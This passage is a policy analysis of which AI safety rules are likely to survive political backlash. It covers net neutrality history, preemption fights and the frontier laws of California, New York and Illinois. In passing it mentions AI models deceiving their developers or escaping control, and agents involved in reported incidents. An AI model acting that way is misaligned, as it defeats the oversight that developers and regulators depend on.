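A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The law's supporters must then get a renewal past every veto point that would otherwise have protected the law from repeal. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban expired in 2004 without its opponents having to pass a repeal.

But a temporary law can become permanent if it has organized beneficiaries. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years. Internet companies and their customers liked the ban, and Congress kept extending it until making it permanent in 2016. A temporary federal ban on state AI laws could be extended in the same way, so anyone who accepts one expecting it to lapse on schedule may be wrong.

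### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging them for faster delivery. Congress never put it into a statute, so the rules depended on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose five members normally include three from the president's party.

| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
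| February 2015 | A Democratic majority on the FCC adopts strong rules | 3–2 |
| December 2017 | A Republican majority repeals them | 3–2 |
| April 2024 | A Democratic majority restores them | 3–2 |
| January 2025 | A federal appeals court strikes them down | 3–0 |

Public opinion on net neutrality did not swing back and forth as the rules did. In a University of Maryland survey released two days before the 2017 repeal, 83% of people who had read arguments from both sides opposed it, including 75% of Republicans. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the repeal, with three Republicans joining the Democrats, but the House never voted on the measure. Voters in both parties agreed while their parties' commissioners did not, and few people choose a president based on this issue.

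The FCC could not reliably gauge opinion from the public comments either. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the repeal were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, mostly using real people's names without permission. The attorney general did not find that the companies knew about the fraud. Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality, and a single college student submitted most of those with a computer program.

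The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, because commissioners had taken sides long before and an agency isn't supposed to count comments like votes. But the fake comments made the genuine ones easier to dismiss. A language model could now word every fake comment differently, which would make a similar campaign harder to detect in a rulemaking on AI.

The 2025 ruling showed that a rule can also fall because courts stop deferring to the agency that wrote it. Courts had upheld both the 2015 rules and most of the 2017 repeal, largely because they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. Six months later, the appeals court interpreted the communications law without deferring to the FCC and decided that it did not let the agency regulate broadband this way. An AI rule based on an old, general statute would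 run the same risk, even under a president who supported it.

State law was more durable. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and the Justice Department sued within hours. When the FCC repealed its own rules, it had also tried to forbid such state laws, but a court held in 2019 that it couldn't issue a blanket ban after giving up its authority to regulate broadband. The Justice Department dropped its suit after President Biden took office, and California's law was still in force when the federal rules fell for the second time.

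### What outlived Biden's AI order

Biden signed the executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, along with dozens of other Biden orders and memoranda. By then agencies had finished most of the tasks Biden had set them, and revoking the order could not undo the guidelines they had published or the hiring they had done.

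| Part of the order, or work that followed from it | After January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers report the training and testing of very powerful models | Ended |
| AI Safety Institute | Kept, with a new name and mission |
| Agencies list the AI systems they use | Kept |
| Human oversight and appeals when agencies use AI | Kept |
| Notice to people affected by an agency's AI, and a chance to opt out | Dropped |
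| Threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for the most powerful models | Used in California's and New York's laws |

The rows on agencies' own use of AI come from a 2024 White House memorandum and its April 2025 replacement, which Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) compared in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. They point out that agencies' lists of AI systems date back to December 2020, during Trump's first term. That may have helped the lists survive, since a president has less reason to drop a policy he started himself. The replacement dropped the requirement to tell people that an agency had used AI on them.

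The reporting duty, the only part that directly bound AI developers, was the part that ended. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular but did not finish it before the administration changed. If it had, the next administration would at least have had to repeal the rule or openly refuse to enforce it.

Shortly before the revocation, Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that advocates had devoted too much of their first opportunity to binding rules and too little to institutions. A testing institute provokes less organized opposition, and its expertise can be useful when a new policy window opens. Leicht also warned that tying the American institute to a contested order had put it at risk. The institute survived, which supports the argument for building institutions. But in June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it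 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A legislature that wants an institute to keep its mission has to write that mission into a statute.

### Congress and the attempt to override state laws

After Trump revoked Biden's order, most of the remaining American rules on catastrophic AI risk were state laws or bills, and Congress was the obvious place for opponents to stop them. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill, which passed the House 215 to 214. Republican Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill because of it.

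The Senate could pass a budget bill with a simple majority, so the sponsors tied the ban to federal broadband grants to make it look like a spending measure. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version with an exception for laws on children's online safety. Blackburn backed out, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

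That margin overstates senators' support for state AI laws, because Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to lose. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating similar language again. Congress passed the annual defense bill in December without it.

### The December 2025 order

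A president can't override state laws by executive order, and Trump did not try to in his order of December 11, 2025. Instead, he mainly told federal officials to sue states, list "onerous" state laws and withhold grants, as Bullock (2025) described in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. An earlier draft had criticized California's frontier AI law by name. The final order singled out only Colorado's AI law, as Axios noted in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

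Bullock doubted that most of the lawsuits could succeed. One theory was that state AI laws place too heavy a burden on trade between states. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork and said that such claims generally depend on a state discriminating against outsiders in favor of its own businesses. New York's and California's AI laws don't do that. Another theory was that federal regulations already override the state laws, but there are hardly any federal AI regulations. The FCC had much the same problem with California's net neutrality law.

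Bullock thought the threat to grants was more likely to influence states. At risk was an estimated $21 billion or more that states had not planned to spend on building networks, out of a $42.45 billion broadband program. Small rural states need this money badly, unlike California and New York, which can afford to lose it. The threat would therefore work best in Republican states, whose politicians also have more reason to avoid a fight with Trump. Lawfare traced the claimed authority to provisions on the approval and use of broadband money, which Congress wrote without mentioning AI laws.

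Federal officials carried out only some of these instructions:

| Instruction | What had happened by the fall of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Challenge state laws in court | Justice Department joined one company's lawsuit and filed a statement in another |
| List "onerous" state laws by March 11 | Commerce Department missed the deadline |
| Withhold broadband money | About $20 billion on hold, but for states in general |
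| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Draft statement published for comment |
| Recommend a law to Congress | Framework released |

In April, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's old law. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this appears to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it would require companies to prevent unintentional racial or sexual disparities but still let them discriminate to promote diversity. That argument does not apply to a law about safety plans for frontier models.

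The second case is harder to reconcile with the White House's assurance, reported by ABC News, that it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota can fine a website or app up to $500,000 if a user makes a banned image, even if the company didn't know. The department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law, but argued that it went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry.

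The Commerce Department had still not released its list when the law firm Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In the meantime, others suggested targets. S&P Global reported that Representatives Evans and Langworthy added New York's frontier AI law in a letter, arguing that it made the state a "de facto national regulator."

In June the head of the agency in charge of the broadband money promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting at the end of September. The delay gives states reason to worry about what the guidance will say, but it affected states whether or not they had passed AI laws, so it doesn't show that the government was punishing any of them for regulating AI.

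The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. The FTC argues that a company may be deceiving customers if it secretly alters a model's output for ideological reasons, and that a state can't require such deception. Colorado had already replaced the law by the time the comment period ended on July 31. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the original law never expressly required companies to build ideological bias into their models.

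Despite this, states passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count cited by S&P Global, and they introduced even more bills in 2026. But a threat can deter legislators without a lawsuit, and these totals leave out the bills they decided not to write. Doug Fiefia's first children's safety bill in Utah is one publicly known case of a threat working this way.

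### From a ban to a bargain

In its 2026 framework, the White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with its approach, and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. House members then began to offer federal safety requirements in exchange for limits on state regulation.

In June Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) notes that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into statute, which would make them harder for a president to end.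 A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and important members of both parties attacked it.

Obernolte introduced a fuller bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The move from a bare ban in 2025 to a bill with audits in 2026 suggests that state laws had given safety advocates something to bargain with, since the industry would have had much less reason to accept federal duties without them.

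Gaikwad and colleagues found that the preemption proposals they reviewed focused on AI development and exempted state government purchases, so a state could probably still decide how its own agencies use AI and whether residents can appeal.

In September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but unlikely to move quickly. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. They will take control in January 2027 and can block a bill that only overrides state laws. Trump can veto a strict safety law until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw the threat of a veto as an opening for lighter regulation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith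 (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible.

Congress will most likely leave the state laws in place for the next two years. If it acts, it will probably trade federal duties for some preemption of state law, because neither side can pass its preferred bill alone. Supporters of safety rules should check that the federal duties in any such deal start no later than the preemption, to avoid a gap like the one that followed Vermont's food-labeling law.

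### How partisan the votes have been

Most state AI safety laws passed with votes from both parties. Illinois passed its frontier AI law almost unanimously. The table lists other AI regulation votes with known counts.

| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate, SB 1047, May 2024 | 32 | 1 |
| California Assembly, SB 1047, August 2024 | 49 | 15 |
| New York Senate, frontier AI law, June 2025 | 58 | 1 |
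| New York Assembly, frontier AI law, June 2025 | 119 | 22 |
| U.S. Senate, removing the ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | 99 | 1 |
| Colorado Senate, replacement AI law, May 2026 | 34 | 1 |
| Colorado House, replacement AI law, May 2026 | 57 | 6 |

These majorities are far larger than the FCC's 3–2 votes on net neutrality, but some are less impressive than they look. Colorado's legislators voted to weaken an existing law. SB 1047 lost support as it became better known, and the governor then vetoed it. Legislators may also vote for a popular bill that they expect to pass anyway.

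Party sorting, in which politicians and later voters line up on an issue by party, would matter most for the weakest legal forms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each four-year term, independently of the others, has a 50% chance of a president from the party less friendly to AI rules, and a 20% chance that this party also controls both chambers of Congress. If the parties broadly agree on AI, such a president has a 10% chance of revoking a safety order, and such a Congress has a 5% chance of repealing a safety statute. If the parties are sorted, those chances rise to 80% and 30%.

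| | Chance of lasting three terms if the parties agree | If the parties are sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 86% | 22% |
| Federal statute | 97% | 83% |

In the example, legal form hardly matters while the parties agree, but it matters a great deal once they disagree. Legislators therefore gain the most by passing a statute while both parties support it, even though it seems unnecessary then. Waiting is risky because support can fall quickly, as Republican support for school vaccine requirements did, dropping 22 points in four years.

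Sorting could happen in several ways. Democrats won Congress in a year when AI skeptics mainly attacked Republicans, and a Republican president opposes many state AI laws. If a Democratic Congress sent Trump a series of AI bills and he vetoed them, voters would learn which party supported regulation and which opposed it. Leicht argued that when safety advocates join with unions or civil rights groups to pass a broad bill, they gain votes but also inherit their allies' opponents. But Obernolte and Trahan's bill shows that Republicans and Democrats could still write AI rules together in the summer of 2026.

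### The case against entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to undo, and there are good reasons to be suspicious of it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", and argued that every law should expire after 19 years so that one generation could not govern the next. Under a narrower legal principle, a legislature can't pass an ordinary law that its successors can't repeal. If 60% of voters come to think an AI rule is a mistake, it is hard to justify letting a 40% minority keep it.

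Technical change makes this objection stronger for AI. A privacy law that Congress passed in 1986 let police obtain emails more than 180 days old from a provider without a warrant. At the time, people usually downloaded their email and the provider's copy disappeared, so Congress assumed that owners had abandoned any messages left that long. The provision was still in the statute decades later, when most people kept years of mail online. Updating the law proved too hard even though Congress had not entrenched it. A frontier AI law that required a seven-eighths vote to amend could become useless much faster.

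Entrenchment can also protect a law that blocks safety regulation. Veto points would make a federal ban on state AI laws as hard to repeal as a federal safety law, and the ban's beneficiaries would have more money to defend it than the safety law's beneficiaries would.

Madison replied to Jefferson that people could not rely on any law if laws constantly expired, and that later generations benefit from many of the commitments they inherit. His argument has some force for AI safety. A developer won't build a costly testing program for a rule that may be gone after the next election, and a catastrophe could permanently harm people who had no vote when a temporary majority relaxed the rules. Most defenders of entrenchment also want only a delay or a second vote, which would still let a lasting majority change the law.

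A more practical approach is to make the duty hard to repeal while leaving its details adjustable. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for the most powerful models without new legislation. California's law requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them. A review clause like California's prompts legislators to reconsider the law but, unlike a sunset clause, leaves it in force if they do nothing.

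However, an unfriendly official could raise an adjustable threshold until it covered no existing model. Congress addressed a similar problem in its appliance efficiency law, which lets the Energy Department tighten standards but not weaken them. In 2025 the department proposed to weaken or drop a number of standards anyway, so even a one-way rule needs someone willing to enforce it in court. A one-way rule would also be a mistake if the original threshold turned out to be too strict, because officials couldn't loosen it. A fairer arrangement might let officials loosen a threshold only after publishing their evidence and giving legislators enough time to object.

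### When a successor inherits the machinery

A rule can stay fully in effect and still become dangerous if a government that would abuse it takes power. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, modeled this problem mathematically for governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. In the model, officials set up safeguards, then adopt automated procedures, and then hand both to a successor, who is autocratic with probability δ and otherwise democratic.

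To defend AI-assisted decisions in court, a government needs fixed criteria, repeatable checks and good records. These make blatant violations easier to catch, but insiders can also use them to learn which actions will pass review and which will trigger a warning. Peterson calls this boundary the "alignment surface", a term unrelated to the alignment of the AI system itself. An autocratic successor can study the boundary, revise a decision until it passes, and repeat this thousands of times.

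Suppose a president wants a regulatory agency to harass political opponents. In a traditional agency, many officials would have to cooperate, and some would refuse or talk to a journalist. An automated system would produce plausible justifications without objecting. In Peterson's model, making the system both more auditable and more standardized can therefore increase the risk of abuse once safeguards deter open violations. Later democratic governments may also find the procedures too embedded to remove.

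Peterson's model is about governments' own use of AI, so it applies to safety rules for developers only by analogy. The analogy is closest for a power to approve or block models, which an agency could use to stop a model that helps people build biological weapons or to punish a company whose chatbot criticizes the president. In June 2026, the American government held back Anthropic's models with little explanation, using powers that Congress wrote for another purpose.

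Suppose an approval power does 10 units of good a year under an honest government and 30 units of harm under one that abuses it (these numbers are also invented). If δ is the chance that the government is abusive, the power is worth having when (1 − δ) × 10 is greater than δ × 30, which means δ must be below 25%. Entrenching the power doesn't change that cutoff, but it prolongs both the good and the harm. People who disagree about whether to entrench AI licensing may therefore be disagreeing about δ, or about how much damage a bad government could do.

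Peterson recommends judging safeguards partly by how a future insider acting in bad faith could use them, but does not conclude that governments should give up audits or standard procedures. For AI safety, this favors dividing powers between bodies, so that the people who test a model can't also block it, and giving developers a quick appeal to an independent court. Testers could also vary their methods to make the process harder to manipulate. But companies want to know in advance what they must do to pass, and a regulator with secret or changing tests has more room to be unfair.

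## Which AI safety measures are likely to survive a backlash

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. These laws don't let any official block a model, so a future hostile government could do little damage with them. Duties like these have a good chance of surviving a backlash. Requiring approval before release could do more to prevent a catastrophe, but that requirement would be much less likely to survive.

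### What the frontier AI laws require

The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

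The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish a plan for assessing and reducing these risks. The developer must review the plan every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

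The state can fine a developer that breaks its own plan, but it doesn't decide what the plan must promise. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says New York's law likewise relies on transparency instead of prescribing technical safeguards.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; new text March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
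| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration in January 2027; safety plans and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
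| Fees on large developers to pay for oversight | No | Yes | Yes |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

New York's law changed the most before it was final. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks, according to a commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then replaced the original text with one based on California's law, without the ban. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect,"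 in which other states follow California.

New York also created an office within its financial regulator and charges large developers fees to fund it. Illinois charges similar fees. These fees give both states some protection against budget cuts, because closing an office that developers fund would save taxpayers little.

Illinois added the audits through its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars it from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make payment depend on the result and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which may encourage lenient audits.

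The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Legislators had made several concessions. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that they moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, ruled out private lawsuits, and clarified the audit rules to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others.

### Where the laws stand in December 2026

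Only California's law is fully in force. Its first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the reporting works. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

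One of those choices is how to read the narrow definition of a reportable incident. The definition covers actual catastrophes, deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and models that deceive their own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach in Australia injured nobody, so a similar breach in California would probably not count unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in that way.

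The European Union has a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach. Legal uncertainty about what companies must report may be part of the reason. A reporting duty can therefore stay in force for years without covering the most informative incidents.

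Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. These clauses weaken the argument that state laws make companies do everything twice, but they would not protect the laws if Congress overrode them.

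### Six questions about any measure

The histories of earlier rules suggest six questions to ask about an AI safety measure:

- How hard is it to undo legally? A company can drop a pledge in an afternoon, whereas repealing a statute takes a legislature and usually a governor or president.
- Do ordinary users feel its cost? People who can't start their car or open an app soon look for someone to blame.
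- Does its cost fall on a few strong opponents? They have the money and the motive to keep fighting after everyone else has lost interest.
- Who would defend it? The most reliable defenders are people who would lose money, work or protection if it ended.
- Do both parties support it? If so, a change of government is much less of a threat.
- Has it taken effect? Until then, opponents can forecast its costs and nobody can point to anyone it has helped.

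The answers can't simply be added up, because one can outweigh the rest or change how much another matters. Legal form hardly matters while both parties support a measure, but it can decide the outcome once they disagree. A company's pledge may be unlikely to last just because the company can withdraw it alone. A measure with rich opponents can still last if its defenders are equally well organized, as the makers of CFC substitutes were.

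### Ratings for ten kinds of measure

The ratings below assume that a measure is already law, or that a company has already promised it, when the public turns against AI rules. "Good" means at least a 70% chance that the measure is in force five years later and keeps most of its practical effect. "Fair" means 40% to 70%, and "poor" means less than 40%. A state rule counts as surviving if a federal rule with about the same effect replaces it. The percentages are judgments, and the confidence column shows how likely each rating is to hold up as more evidence comes in.

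| Measure | Prospects | Main reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Good | Users don't notice it; it is cheap for large developers; in force in California | Medium |
| Outside audits | Fair | Some large developers accept them, but the industry is divided; not in effect until 2028 | Low |
| Whistleblower protection | Good | Costs little; hard to oppose in public; in force in California | Medium |
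| Approval before release | Poor | Users notice delays; developers could lose a whole product | Medium |
| Limits on computing power, and pauses | Poor | Very costly for every leading developer; rivals abroad may not follow | Medium |
| Liability | Fair | Rests partly on old and general law; the industry wants a shield | Low |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Good | Parents defend them; states run by either party have adopted them | Medium |
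| Chip export controls | Fair | A president can loosen them; chipmakers lobby for changes | Medium |
| Government testing institutes | Fair | Impose no duties; governments can change their budget or mission | Medium |
| Company commitments | Poor | One company can end them alone; competition gives it a reason to | High |

Disclosure rules have support well beyond the three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety plans and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A Republican introduced the Michigan bill. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, found that the state AI laws of 2023 to 2025 reflected a growing consensus rather than a confusing patchwork.

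Votes in California were less reassuring. The state senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), but Senator Scott Wiener had not yet added most of the transparency requirements. The vote on the final text was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and both of the bill's listed sponsors were Democrats. The final bill was probably never in danger, but unanimous support for an early draft is weak evidence of support for the final law.

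Confidence in the rating for disclosure is only medium because dangerous models could come to fall below the fixed computing threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also describes the opposite risk, that an overly broad threshold imposes unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. If the 10²⁶ threshold begins to cover ordinary business software, the laws will gain many more opponents.

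Outside audits are the hardest measure to rate. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Capitol News Illinois. That objection will weaken if somebody writes good standards before 2028. Until then, there are no established auditing firms to defend the requirement. A draft of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 to give such firms time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law doesn't require audits.

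A company that treats its staff fairly has to change almost nothing to comply with whistleblower protections. The protections also cover few people. In both states, they apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though general whistleblower laws cover some of their colleagues. Developers have little reason to lobby for the repeal of a right that so few employees hold.

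The right to sue under existing law will probably survive a backlash better than new liability rules. Legislators have repeatedly given up new liability rules to get AI bills passed, and New York and Illinois both state that their frontier laws create no right for private citizens to sue. But all three frontier laws leave existing legal rights untouched. A person injured by an AI system can still sue for negligence under principles that courts have applied for generations, and trial lawyers are well organized to defend that right. Congress or a state could remove it by passing a liability shield for developers, though it is hard to say how likely that is. Courts have also decided too few AI cases to show how useful the right is in practice.

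Drug approval is the best argument against the poor rating for approval before release. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it. Patients notice when a drug is late and companies lose money while they wait, but the system has survived decades of complaints about both. It began after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and companies then built their businesses around it, which gave them a reason to defend it. An AI approval system might gain similar defenders if it lasted long enough. The difficulty would be surviving the first few years, when users in other countries might already have a model that Americans were waiting for.

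A pause in AI development, or a cap on the computing power used for training, would also be vulnerable because it would do little unless other countries joined in, and public support for international rules is weakest in the two leading AI powers. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents in five of the seven countries they surveyed preferred international regulation of AI, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. An American president could therefore leave an AI treaty without defying strong public support for it.

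Chatbot rules for children have the broadest political support of any measure in the table. ABC News found that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states had restricted how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. *AI Policy Contagion*, a critique from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, says some states are combining such rules with requirements for frontier AI, partly to get around President Trump's order against state AI laws. The main threats to the children's rules are age checks that annoy adults and lawsuits claiming the rules restrict free speech.

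Export controls have already survived one change of party in the White House, though with changes. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) uses the American chip controls of October 2022 as an example of how a policy affects organizations it doesn't name. Chipmakers lobbied to change the technical thresholds, and China responded with its own export controls. American consumers hardly feel any of this. In a backlash, the controls would most likely remain, but companies would be allowed to sell more types of chips.

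The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing institute, would be more secure if Congress established it in law. The Institute for Law & AI describes a federal bill, known as GAAIA, that would do this and give the center $100 million a year. The bill would also put the center in charge of a new system of audits, which would make it more useful and harder to abolish but give developers more reason to oppose it.

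Company commitments have the worst record. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough, even if competitors carried on, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. California's law was already in force but could not have prevented the change, because it lets developers rewrite their safety plans as long as they publish their reasons. Nine months later, in November, The Next Web reported that critics had cited the decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company."

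### How the kind of opinion turn changes the ratings

Four measures keep the same rating whichever way public opinion turns. Whistleblower protection and child-safety rules are rated good in either case, because people want them when they are angry and don't oppose them when they are indifferent. Export controls are rated fair because they depend more on the president and on relations with China than on voters' feelings about AI. Company commitments are rated poor. The table shows the other six measures.

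| Measure | People turn against the rules | People turn against AI | People lose interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Good | Good | Fair |
| Outside audits | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Approval before release | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Limits on computing power, and pauses | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Liability | Fair | Good | Good |
| Government testing institutes | Fair | Fair | Poor |

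Public anger at AI helps the strictest measures most. After a serious accident, users might accept delays to new models for the sake of safety, and politicians who opposed requiring approval before release would have to explain why. The requirement's durability rating rises only to fair because the fear would probably fade within five years, while the delays would continue. Sweden's nuclear phase-out had the same problem because its deadline fell long after the accident that prompted it.

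Disclosure rules would survive a backlash against AI, though perhaps as the minimum requirements of a stricter law. If the public lost interest instead, legislators would probably not repeal the rules, but they might not bother to update the computing threshold or widen the definition of an incident.

Testing institutes have the most to lose from public indifference. Downs expected agencies created during a period of alarm to outlive it, and a testing institute probably would. But each generation of models can do more, so it takes more work to test. An institute whose budget stays flat for five years could keep its staff and still fall far behind the companies it is supposed to check.

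Liability, by contrast, is more likely to survive public inattention than public hostility. Voters who dislike AI rules might support a law shielding developers from lawsuits if told that lawsuits were delaying new products. Politicians have little reason to pass such a law when voters aren't paying attention. Industry lobbyists might still get one into a long bill unnoticed, so confidence in this rating is also low.

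The ratings for audits and approval before release are most worth revisiting after an accident. The order barely changes near the top of the list, where whistleblower and child-safety rules rank, or at the bottom, where company promises rank.

### Do the questions fit what happened before?

The table applies the six questions to well-known rules at the time opponents attacked them.

| Rule | In its favor | Against it | Outcome |
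|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | In effect | Every driver felt it; nobody needed it | Fell after 14 months |
| Federal net neutrality rules | Voters of both parties supported them | Three commissioners could repeal them; broadband companies opposed them | Fell in 2017 and again in 2025 |
| Canada's consumer carbon charge | In effect; most households got back more than they paid | Drivers felt it; the parties were divided; a prime minister could set it to zero | Ended after six years |
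| Colorado's 2024 AI law | A statute; consumers felt no cost | Many employers and technology companies opposed it; not in effect | Replaced after two years |
| American limits on CFCs | A statute and a treaty; makers of substitutes defended them | Some House Republicans opposed them | Lasted |
| Seat-belt laws | In effect; state statutes | Every driver felt them; carmakers stopped needing them after 1989 | Lasted in 49 states |

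Five of the six outcomes look about right, but this is weak evidence. The questions are partly based on these same cases, so a good fit is almost guaranteed. An answer would also be easy to adjust after the fact, for example by judging broadband companies to be strong opponents just because they won.

Almost all seat-belt laws survived, even though drivers felt them every day and few groups had money at stake, because drivers got used to them. A rule's survival may therefore depend on whether people have had time to stop noticing it, rather than on whether it has taken effect. AI rules that interrupt users, such as identity checks, might become tolerable in the same way if they lasted through their first year or two.

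The bargaining over AI bills in 2025 and 2026 provides a slightly fairer test, because those bills contained both strong and weak measures. The first version of New York's bill combined disclosure, incident reporting and a ban on risky releases. All three faced the same governor and lobbyists, and none had taken effect. Disclosure and reporting survived, but the ban was removed. California kept disclosure and whistleblower protection but dropped the audits. Both results match the ratings.

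Illinois kept its audits, which is consistent with a "fair" rating but couldn't be predicted from one. Another California law, passed in 2025, also fits the pattern. It required large online platforms to visibly label AI-generated content, and R Street reports that Governor Newsom asked legislators to fix the requirement before it took effect.

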